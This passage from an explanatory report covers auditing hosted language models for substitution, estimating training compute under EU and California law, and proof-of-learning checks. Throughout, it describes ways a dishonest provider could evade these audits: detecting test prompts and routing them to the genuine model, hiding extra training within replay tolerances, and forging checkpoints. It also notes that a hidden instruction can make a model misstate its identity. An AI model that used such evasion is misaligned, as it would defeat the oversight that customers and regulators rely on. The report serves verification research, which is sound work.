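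Their main tool, LLMmap, sends each endpoint a set of carefully chosen questions and finds which known model gives the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the best match was not the advertised model. At three more (12.5%), the best match was correct but the answers differed unusually far from the official ones.

In a controlled trial, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints about 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so false alarms can't plausibly explain all 11 mismatches. Seven mismatches pointed to a smaller, older or less capable model than the customer had ordered. For example, two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model with published weights. The other four pointed to a larger or newer model. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that substitution, so some of those cases may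 be careless routing or test errors.

A low score doesn't prove substitution either. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet LLMmap identified the model served by all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resellers may have been running the right model with bad settings, although the experiment can't show this. Zhang and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't establish what the resellers intended or cover the 14 services they didn't audit.

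### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Outsiders with a trusted copy of the advertised model can send the same prompts to the copy and the service, then compare the answers. The answers will rarely be identical, even when the service is honest. Cai and colleagues set two models to pick the most probable word every time, which should have removed the randomness. Over 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

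The comparison therefore has to be statistical. One method, called model equality testing, gives any two answers a similarity score by counting the positions at which they have the same word. It then calculates:

difference = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the reference's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Each term is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose every answer is either "yes" or "no", and 80% of the reference's answers are "yes" but only 50% of the service's are. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.68 (0.8² + 0.2²), two service answers with probability 0.5, and a reference answer and a service answer with probability 0.5. The difference is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if "yes" were equally common in both.

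Two sets of answers from the same model can differ by chance, so the tester pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two new groups and calculates the difference again. Repeating this perhaps a thousand times shows how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. If the original difference is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, the tester concludes that the service and the reference differ.

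Cai and colleagues found that this method and others based only on text often missed quantisation. Software trained to tell an 8-bit model's text from the original's was right about half the time, no better than chance. Benchmarks were hardly more useful, since a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. On smaller models, model equality testing caught the 8-bit version less than a fifth of the time. It did better on larger models, but if only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, it flagged the service about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

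They also tried asking models to identify themselves. The answers usually gave the right model family but rarely the right size or precision, and a hidden instruction could make a model give a false identity.

The probabilities that the model assigned to each word are better evidence, because small changes to the model's weights alter them. Some APIs report these probabilities, but a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can stop reporting them. Even with these probabilities, the tester needs a copy of the model for comparison.

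### Allowing for honest differences

Hosts can run the same model weights in many legitimate ways. They may choose a different temperature, discourage the model from repeating itself or add standing instructions to every request. These choices change the answers, so an auditor needs a tolerance, just as the mint needed a remedy.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, propose a way to set one. They reason that an honest change of settings shifts all of a service's answers together, while occasionally substituting another model adds a few answers that look out of place. Their audit has four steps.

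1. The auditor sends 200 prompts and collects one answer to each.

2. The auditor's own copy of the model measures how surprising each answer is. A word that the model thought improbable is more surprising than one it expected. The auditor subtracts the surprise expected in the model's own writing and divides by its typical variation. An answer that scores 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than it should be.

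3. The auditor adjusts the temperature of the reference copy until the 200 scores average as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause.

4. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are too many, the service fails.

To decide how many is too many, the researchers ran the model themselves with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For each combination, they found the count that an honest service would exceed only 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the limit. The limit was 5 to 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The remedy at the pyx became too generous as the sample grew, but this limit doesn't, because the researchers found it by simulating audits of the actual size.

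They tested the method with 143,955 responses. None of the 26 honest endpoints failed more than 6.9% of its simulated audits. In 16 experiments, a substitute model answered 10% of requests. The audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of these experiments, and the median detection rate was about 99%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took a few minutes of computing.

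The audit rarely detected some substitutes. When one endpoint's copy of the previous Qwen release replaced the current one and gave long answers, the audit caught it at most 7% of the time, even if the older model answered a quarter of the requests. Services with 4-bit weights almost always passed when their answers were short.

The results also depend on which settings the auditor counts as legitimate. When the researchers left out penalties for repetition, the developer's own endpoint failed 26.9% of audits with short answers. Another host, which openly added its own instructions to every request, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, although nothing suggests it used a different model.

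### When honest changes are larger than dishonest ones

One tolerance may not be enough for coding agents. A host can switch off a model's step-by-step reasoning or give it different instructions, and this can change an agent's behaviour more than substituting a cheaper model would. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far versions of the model Qwen3.5-27B were from its default behaviour. Three honest configurations had median distances of 4.6 to 13.5 on their scale, while three altered versions had distances of only 1.7 to 3.1. When they widened the tolerance to pass every honest configuration, the test caught only 26.3% of substitutes.

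Sending more tasks increases false accusations of fraud if the auditor accepts only the default configuration, because the extra evidence makes it easier to detect that an honest host has changed a setting. In one set of experiments, the rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% to 37.0% when the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four.

CertClaim instead starts with a list of the configurations that a provider is allowed to use. The auditor runs the genuine model in each one and records several kinds of evidence, such as how the agent approaches a task and how it answers special test questions. The provider fails only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. This stops a dishonest provider from using one configuration to explain the agent's approach to the task and another to explain its answers.

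Lu and colleagues tested the method on eight advertised models, using 44 models in all and about 37,000 agent runs. They report an average AUC of 0.992, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen substitute looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service. None of the six earlier methods they tried averaged above 0.77, and each made too many false accusations in at least a third of the settings.

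Detection was weakest for models made by blending the advertised model with its predecessor. Providers could also learn to recognise the test questions. When Lu and colleagues simulated a provider that sent half of those questions to the genuine model, detection of a 4-bit substitute fell to 15%. An audit is harder to recognise when its tasks resemble customers' work.

### A developer that checks its hosts

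Some developers themselves test the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can host them and sell access. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) introduced a new version of a public tool for comparing these hosts, because Kimi K2's performance varied between them. It focused on how well the model used external tools.

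Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the announcement of a later version, describes six checks. A host must first pass a check that it applies the required settings. The other five cover reading text in images, interpreting pictures, long mathematical answers, using tools and programming. Long answers can reveal damage from quantisation that short ones hide. Moonshot AI publishes reference scores for its own API, including 98.4% on a mathematics competition and 91.0% on reading text in images. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

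The company investigated complaints about low scores and found that a significant portion came from hosts using the wrong settings, which is consistent with a reseller running the right model badly. This is a good reason to check settings before accusing anyone of substitution.

Moonshot AI competes with these hosts to sell access to Kimi, so it has an interest in the results. Publishing most of the tests, though not the programming test, reduces this problem because others can repeat them. But publication also lets a dishonest host recognise the questions and send only those to the genuine model.

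### When there is no trusted copy

All of these tests compare the service with something the tester already trusts.

| Test | What the tester compares the service with | Works on resellers of a sealed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | The tester's own copy of the model | No |
| LLMmap | Answers from known models, including official APIs | Yes |
| API-TAIL | The tester's own copy of the model | No |
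| CertClaim | The tester's own copy or the developer's API | Yes |
| Kimi Vendor Verifier | Scores from the developer's API | Only if the developer publishes such scores |

None of them can show that the developer of a sealed model is serving the model it advertises. For models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, CertClaim treats the developer's API as genuine by definition, so if the developer replaced the model behind that API, the reference would change too.

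An outside evaluator can partly get around this by saving several thousand answers from a test in January and comparing them with new ones in June, using the same statistics. A clear difference would show that something had changed, though perhaps only a setting. If there is no difference, the developer may still have recognised the old prompts and sent them to the old model, so the evaluator should hold back some similar prompts that the developer has never seen.

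A cooperative developer can mark its model before release, much as a mint marks the edge of a coin. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SUMMARK, a system for models that show users a summary of their reasoning. An auditor secretly assigns a set of words to each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor then counts those words in published summaries. If there are too few, another model probably wrote the summaries.

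Anyone can see a damaged edge on a coin, but only the auditor with the secret list can check this mark. The mark also shows only that the genuine model wrote the summary, so a provider could still use a cheaper model to write the answer.

### Proving which model is running

A more direct approach is attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement of which program and model weights it is running. It uses a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change through ordinary software. Cai and colleagues built a working example. With an evaluator added at the start, the process would go as follows.

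1. The evaluator tests the model while it runs in secure hardware and records the hash of its model weights. If the evaluator instead tested it through an ordinary API and asked the developer for the hash, the developer could give the hash of a different model.

2. To serve customers, the provider starts the program that runs the model inside secure hardware. As the computer starts up, the hardware calculates a hash of the system software, and that software checks the rest of the disk.

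3. The program calculates the hash of the model weights it has loaded and checks that it is the expected one.

4. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays inside the protected area, and the public key lets customers confirm that they are connected to this program.

5. The hardware signs a report on the software it is running, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

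6. The customer's software checks the signature, compares the hashes with the evaluator's record and sends its requests through the protected connection.

The model weights can stay secret, because the hash doesn't reveal them. This makes attestation suitable for sealed models, since outsiders have no reference copy of them. The program that runs the model has to be public, though, or outsiders can't tell whether it checks the weights.

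Attestation needs no statistical tolerance, because changing a single model weight changes the hash. But a harmless repackaging of the file also produces a new hash, just as a switch to a weaker model does, and someone then has to test the new version or show that it is equivalent to the tested one. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would need frequent retesting.

Customers still have to trust the hardware manufacturer to design the protection well and guard its signing keys. The provider usually has physical possession of the machines, so the protection also has to withstand someone who can open them. People with enough expertise also have to read the public program, because its hash can be correct even if the program is designed to deceive customers.

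The attestation report also covers only what its designers chose to include. A provider could run the right model weights but add hidden instructions that change the model's behaviour, or send some questions to a second model. To rule this out, the attested program has to include the instructions and control how every request is handled. Customers also have to check that their own connection goes to the attested machine, since a provider could run one attested machine for inspectors and ordinary ones for everyone else.

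The slowdown from this protection seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small model, with 8 billion weights, on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without the protection. When the model handled 64 requests at once, the protection reduced its output by about 3%, from 971 to 943 words or word fragments per second, and increased the wait for the first one from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by about 15%. The largest models run on many processors at once, and protecting the traffic between those processors could slow output more.

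The hardware was already on sale in 2025, when Cai and colleagues named adoption by providers as the main obstacle. Adoption apparently remained the main obstacle in November 2026, when Lu and colleagues wrote that users of coding-agent services could not use methods that need the provider's cooperation, such as attestation, and that testing from the outside was, as far as they knew, the only feasible approach.

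## Estimating training compute from the finished model

Lawmakers have created legal obligations that depend on training compute, so a developer can gain by reporting a figure just below a threshold. An outsider who doubts the figure might hope to estimate the true amount from the finished model, as an assayer measures the silver in a coin by testing the coin.

### The thresholds in law

The main threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches the most advanced models. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU amended the Act in May 2026 but did not change this threshold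 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated this October).

California's threshold is ten times higher. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the state's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). The law singles out "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A company falls under the law once it starts training a model above the compute threshold, according to the National Law Review.

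The two laws also differ in how easily officials can move the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must amend its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. An earlier draft of California's law would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed this power and instead asked the state's technology department for yearly recommendations.

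In the EU, the developer declares a model's training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, tell developers to estimate this compute before the main training run starts. A developer that expects to pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining its method.

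The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says that its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Regulators can therefore ask for evidence, but they start from the developer's own estimate.

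### What the estimate includes

The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way. A developer that estimates 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the threshold, and it would have had no reason to notify anyone. Like the remedy at the mint, the margin allows for honest error, but a developer could also deliberately underestimate within it. The guidelines partly guard against this by requiring developers to use their best judgement and document their assumptions.

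The developer should count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. If it used a model to generate private training text, it has to count the compute used to generate all of that text, even if it kept only a tenth. If it built on existing model weights, it has to count the compute that went into them.

When a developer declares its training compute, it can leave out failed experiments that only its staff learned from, tests of the finished model, and the training of any "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from. Two developers with equally capable models and equally large computing bills could therefore correctly declare very different figures.

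### Where the formula 6ND comes from

Engineers usually estimate the compute used to train a language model as:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

- C is the training compute in FLOP
- N is the number of model weights used to process each token (a word or word fragment)
- D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting a token again each time the model goes over it

The 6 is the number of operations that one model weight requires for one token.

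1. To predict the next token, the program multiplies the model weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations.

2. The program then works backward from the error in the prediction. It multiplies and adds again to find out how the error depends on the input, because earlier parts of the model produced that input and need correcting too.

3. It multiplies and adds once more to find out how the error depends on the model weight itself, which determines which way to shift it.

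Shifting the model weights takes further operations, but the program does this only once for a batch of perhaps millions of tokens.

The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones in the passage, which is a small part of the total unless the passages are very long. A footnote in the guidelines allows developers to ignore this work if the model has many more weights than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage. This seems to be a slip. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whom the guidelines cite for the formula, compared a twelfth of the token count with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Width is typically in the thousands, while model weights number in the billions. Taken literally, the footnote would let a developer ignore this work in almost any model.

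### Checking a developer's figures against each other

The guidelines also accept an estimate based on hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × rated operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that the training run achieved. If a developer discloses N, D and its chip-hours, an outsider can compare the two estimates.

The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed all three for DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts, as opposed to a dense model, which uses all its weights every time. DeepSeek reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

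C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This is a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the compute by the chip-seconds gives 3.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for each chip.

DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China with the same calculating speed. The Commission uses a rated speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for the H100, which implies a utilisation of 33%. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with less precise 8-bit numbers, for which the rated speed is about twice as high, and utilisation measured against that speed was about 17%. Neither figure is suspicious, because chips are idle much of the time while data reaches them.

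The check would have caught a careless lie. If DeepSeek had claimed the same model and data but only 400,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to perform 2.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is more than its rated speed even with 8-bit numbers. But the check shows only that the figures are compatible. A developer could report half the tokens and half the chip-hours it really used, and the implied speed would be the same.

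Comparing a 6ND estimate with one based on chip hours can also raise questions that outsiders can't answer. One of the Commission's examples, an unnamed "Model H" with 1 billion weights, took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates its compute at 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. 6ND would give the same result only if the developer had used about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest figure the Commission reports for any other language model on its list. Perhaps utilisation was far below 50%. The chips may also have spent time on work that 6ND doesn't count, such as running a larger model for this one to learn from. The Commission presents the hardware estimate without comment, although its two approved methods could give results for this model that differ by a factor of several.

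Most developers don't disclose enough for even this much checking. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated the emissions from training 5,227 popular models with published weights. Few of the developers had disclosed everything the calculation needed, so the researchers filled gaps using patterns from better-documented models or rough assumptions. They also added a factor for restarts and debugging, which keep chips busy for longer than the formula implies.

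### Which figures an outsider can measure

Michaelov and colleagues count a model as open-weight only if the developer releases its weights, a full description of its structure, and code that runs it. From these, anyone can count the model's weights (N) and see how many it uses for each token. But the release may include nothing about the training data.

| Quantity | If the developer publishes the model weights | If the model is sealed |
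|---|---|---|
| Total number of model weights | Anyone can count them | Rough lower limits at best |
| Model weights used per token (N) | Anyone can work it out | Developer's word |
| Tokens processed in training (D) | Developer's word | Developer's word |
| Compute spent generating data | Developer's word | Developer's word |
| Chip-hours | Developer's word | Developer's word |

Even an outsider with a complete copy of the training data could get D badly wrong. Another of the Commission's examples, "Model G", has 2.6 billion weights and a training set of 61 billion tokens, but its developer trained it on that set 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Someone who assumed a single pass would have underestimated the compute by a factor of 164.

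Generated data causes a different error. Suppose a developer uses a model with 200 billion weights to write 2 trillion tokens of private text, keeps the best half and trains a new model with 20 billion weights on it. Writing text requires only the first of the three steps above, so it takes two operations per model weight per token:

- generating the text: 2 × 200 billion × 2 trillion = 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP
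- training the new model: 6 × 20 billion × 1 trillion = 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

The developer should declare 9.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Even an outsider who knew the new model's exact N and D would calculate only 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, missing 87% of the total. A developer that had bought the text from another company might not know the total either.

### Estimating a sealed model's size from famous texts

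Even the number of weights in a sealed model is usually secret. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tries to estimate this number from the model's answers alone. The idea is that nearly every developer's training data includes texts such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and a model with more weights can memorise more of them.

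1. The tester takes fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 famous texts and asks the model for the next word. The tester also does this with four obscure recent texts, to see how well the model predicts words it is unlikely to have memorised. This takes 123,000 prompts.

2. The results give 444 accuracy figures for each model. A statistical method combines them into the single score that best separates the models from one another.

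3. Using 19 dense models of known size, the tester fits a curve that converts the score into a number of weights. An increase of one point in the score means a model about 1.9 times as large.

When Nikolić left out each of the 19 models in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two of the actual size. He therefore halves his estimates to get a lower limit. He takes a second lower limit from the size of the largest of the 19 models that the target model significantly outperforms, and reports whichever limit is higher.

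He then tried the method on 16 mixture-of-experts models with published weights. None of the limits exceeded the true total, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of it. The 86% limit stayed below the true total only because he had halved the estimate. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't seem larger than its total number of weights, but his unhalved estimate for this one was 302 billion and the true total was 176 billion.

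Nikolić's lower limits for 21 sealed models include 433 billion weights for Claude Opus 4.6, 111 billion for GPT-5.4 and 2 billion for GPT-5.4 nano. The limits are plausible and usually rank each company's larger and smaller products in the expected order, but nobody outside the companies can check them. His largest reference models had 405 billion weights, so comparison with them could not produce a limit above that. A developer could also defeat the method by training its model to forget famous texts, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

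The larger problem for estimating compute is that the method gives a lower limit on the total number of weights, while 6ND needs the number used per token. A correct lower limit on a model's size can therefore overstate its training compute. For a later version of DeepSeek-V3, Nikolić's lower limit was 405 billion weights, which is correct, since the model has about 670 billion. An inspector who used 405 billion as N and DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens as D would get 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is eleven times the figure from the disclosed N, and it would wrongly put the model well above the EU's threshold.

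### Recovering training data from model weights

Researchers have had some success inferring a model's training data from its weights. These methods need the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so they don't work on sealed models.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches a large collection of public text for passages that would have pushed the original model's weights toward the final ones. The researchers tested it on a small model fine-tuned to sort news stories into four categories. They used the method to select 1,000 Wikipedia passages, labelled them with the fine-tuned model and trained a fresh copy of the original on them. The copy sorted 80% of stories correctly, compared with 65% for a copy trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the actual fine-tuning data.

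That was their best result for sorting text. With fourteen categories instead of four, the copy got 60% right, against 88% with the true data.

The passages were useful substitutes, but they indicate little about the amount of training. The original fine-tuning used 10,000 examples three times each, while the researchers used 1,000 passages up to 100 times each. Their method also assumes that the investigator already knows the number of training steps, which is close to what someone checking compute is trying to find out.

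*WARP* (Huang, Goyal et al., 2026) instead estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in the fine-tuning data. It blends the weights of the original and fine-tuned models to create a series of models between them, then measures how strongly samples of each kind of text would push each of these models toward the fine-tuned one. Kinds of text that push harder probably made up more of the data.

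The researchers fine-tuned two small, old models, BERT and GPT-2, on sets of 5,000 examples with known proportions of each kind of text. The average error per kind was as low as 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing that every kind was equally common gave an average error of 15.4 points, so the GPT-2 result is only a modest improvement. The investigator also needs samples from the source of the original data.

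Huang and colleagues report that the method stayed accurate whether they stopped training early or continued too long. This helps with finding proportions, but it also means that the estimated proportions don't indicate how long the training lasted. If half the examples were about sport, the correct answer is one half whether there were 5,000 examples or 5 billion.

Neither experiment proves that model weights contain no information about the amount of training. Someone may find a better method, especially for models with many saved checkpoints. But some of the compute that developers have to declare probably leaves no trace in the final model. For instance, text that a developer generates and then discards is never used to train it.

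### Inferring compute from performance

Models trained with more compute generally perform better, so an outsider might try to estimate a model's training compute from its performance, much as the density test uses the fixed densities of metals to infer a coin's composition.

The nearest thing to a fixed density for language models is a scaling law:

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better
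- E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what people will write
- A/N<sup>a</sup> is the extra loss from having a limited number of model weights, which shrinks as N grows
- B/D<sup>b</sup> is the extra loss from having limited data, which shrinks as D grows

Researchers find A, B, E, a and b by training many models and fitting the formula to the results. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 for their dense models. With these values, two very different models can have the same loss:

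| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (N) | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14.5 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.085 |
| Loss (L) | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 8.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

The smaller model took nearly 50% more compute to reach the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine the compute.

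A small error in the measured loss also causes a large error in the compute estimate. Starting from the larger model and increasing N and D by the same factor, a developer would need about 70% more compute to lower the loss by 1%, so an outsider who measured the loss 1% too low would overestimate the compute by about 70%. That is more than twice the error the Commission allows. Measuring the loss also requires the probability the model assigned to each word, which many sealed models don't reveal. Benchmark scores are easier to get, but leaked answers can inflate them.

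These errors might be tolerable if the constants in the formula were fixed, but the constants depend on the methods and data of the people who fitted them, and developers keep improving both. If a new method lets a model learn as much from one token as it used to learn from two, the developer can reach the same loss with half the tokens and half the compute. An outsider using the old constants would estimate twice the compute actually used.

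Faster improvement would cause a much larger error. Suppose an inspector assumes that the loss falls by the same amount every time compute quadruples. In one year a developer quadruples its compute and also improves its methods enough that the loss falls by three times that amount. The inspector would infer three quadruplings, or 64 times as much compute, which is 16 times the true figure. Training data that more closely resembled the inspector's test text could also lead the inspector to overestimate compute.

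Training on another model's outputs also makes performance an unreliable guide to compute. In the earlier example, the new model's declared compute was 9.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The model that generated its training text might have taken 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. The new model would benefit from that compute, but the Commission's guidelines don't require its developer to count it. An inspector who inferred a high figure from the new model's performance could easily accuse an honest developer of lying.

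Unexpectedly good performance is still a reason for regulators to ask questions. In the EU, they may not need to determine how much compute was used, because the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Training compute is more like the charcoal a mint burned to make a penny than the silver in it. A skilled metalworker might guess from the finished penny how much heat it took to melt the silver. But the coin would look the same if the mint had used less charcoal in a better furnace, or more because it melted down a batch and started again. A finished model likewise retains only partial traces of its training, so an inspector who wants the actual compute figure needs evidence from the time of training.

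## Verifying training compute from records and hardware

A developer can save evidence of its training compute while it trains a model, so that an inspector can test those records instead of guessing from the finished model. The mint similarly put sample coins in a box, the pyx, as it made them.

### Replaying parts of a training run

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps a record of its training and an inspector repeats randomly chosen parts of it. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which adds tests for forged records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, collects these ideas and further safeguards. A check that combines them could go as follows.

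1. The inspector supplies a random number that fixes the starting model weights and the order of the training data. The developer then can't start from model weights it has already trained in secret.

2. Every few hundred steps, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model weights partway through training. It sends the inspector a hash of the checkpoint and of the data it has just used.

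3. After training, the inspector picks some segments at random. A segment is the training between two neighbouring checkpoints.

4. The developer hands over the checkpoints and data for those segments, and the inspector checks them against the hashes.

5. The inspector loads the first checkpoint of each segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

6. The inspector checks that the last checkpoint is the model the developer released.

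Each segment starts from the checkpoint that ended the previous one, so they form a chain from the initial weights to the finished model. If the whole chain is genuine, the inspector knows the number of weights (N) and training tokens (D) and can estimate training compute as 6ND without relying on the developer's word.

Once the inspector holds the hashes, the developer can't swap a checkpoint, just as the mint master couldn't swap a coin in the locked box without the warden's key. But a hash shows only that a checkpoint existed by the time the inspector received the hash, so a developer that sends all its hashes at the end has had months to invent a false record. Baker and colleagues also suggest making the computation depend on a value that the inspector issues during training, which would show that the developer did not produce the results before receiving that value.

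Repeating a segment of a training run exposes the developer's model weights and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in a small data centre under shared control. The inspector would supply and run the computers, while the developer would monitor what leaves the data centre and limit how much information can get out.

### How many segments to check

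If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector checks k of them, chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

If 5% of segments are false and an inspector checks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number checked. If only 1% are false, 60 checks find a false segment about 45% of the time, and the inspector needs about 300 checks to reach 95%.

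Checking 60 segments out of 1,000 means repeating 6% of the training. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, that is 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about what it takes to train a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. The developer could cut this to 0.6% by saving 10,000 checkpoints instead of 1,000. But each checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill about 8 petabytes, not counting the other numbers needed to resume training.

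Under this formula, the chance of catching a fraud depends on how many segments are false. Suppose a developer ran twice as many steps as it declared. If it spread the extra steps evenly, every segment would be false and the first replay would expose it. But if it put all the extra training into one segment out of 1,000, declaring a few hundred steps there when it had run for weeks, 60 random checks would have only a 6% chance of finding the false segment.

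Jia and colleagues recognised that random checks rarely find the points where a developer has joined parts of different training runs. The usual solution is to run a test that takes little compute on every segment. For example, the inspector can measure how far the model weights moved between each pair of consecutive checkpoints and look for a sudden jump. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking that the model's performance improves as scaling laws predict. They acknowledge that such tests are rules of thumb, and that someone may find a forgery that passes all of them.

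A developer could also hide the fraud in its code. A program presented as training software might copy out finished model weights hidden in the training data. An inspector who ran it would reproduce the developer's results every time, so someone also has to check that the code trains a model.

### Why an honest replay gives different numbers

Even an honestly reported segment rarely replays exactly, because chips store numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number disappears in the rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

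Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, which can slightly change the results. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so these differences can build up over a segment. Even an honest replay would therefore fail a comparison of hashes, so the inspector has to compare the numbers themselves and allow some tolerance, like the remedy at the mint.

A dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance. Suppose ordinary rounding shifts each of a million model weights by 0.001. The usual measure of total distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is then 1. An inspector who allows a distance of 1 would also have to accept a change of 0.1, a hundred times the normal error, to each of just 100 weights.

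*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm an attacker could do within such a tolerance. The test used 100 examples on which the language model Qwen3-4B was right but nearly undecided between two answers. The attack slightly altered the model's training to make it choose the wrong answer. With no check, this changed 86 of the 100 answers. Under a check based on proof-of-learning's distance between model weights, it changed none when the inspector compared results after every step, but all 100 when comparisons were 2,000 steps apart, because a longer segment needs a wider tolerance.

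They also tested proof-of-training-data, which relies on a model predicting text unusually well just after training on it. The attack still changed 86 answers. The researchers had adapted the earlier methods themselves and tested them against an attack aimed at a few answers. Enough extra training to matter for a legal threshold would presumably change the model far more than rounding does, so it should be much harder to hide within the tolerance.

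A model can show the expected traces of all its declared data and still have trained on other data, as Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses*. This gap in the memorisation test matters more for compute. In their experiments, the test often missed added data.

### Three recent systems

OVIG replaces the single distance with a more detailed comparison. After replaying a segment, the inspector calculates how the next training step would shift each model weight, once from the replayed result and once from the developer's checkpoint. The differences between the two sets of shifts must stay within limits at a series of percentiles, from the smallest differences to the largest. Su and colleagues set these limits by running honest training on different chips, drawn from ten types, and tripling the differences they saw.

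None of the 100 targeted answers changed under this check. It also caught every simpler shortcut tested, such as skipping a tenth of each batch of data, and it wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments when the limits were reused on different data.

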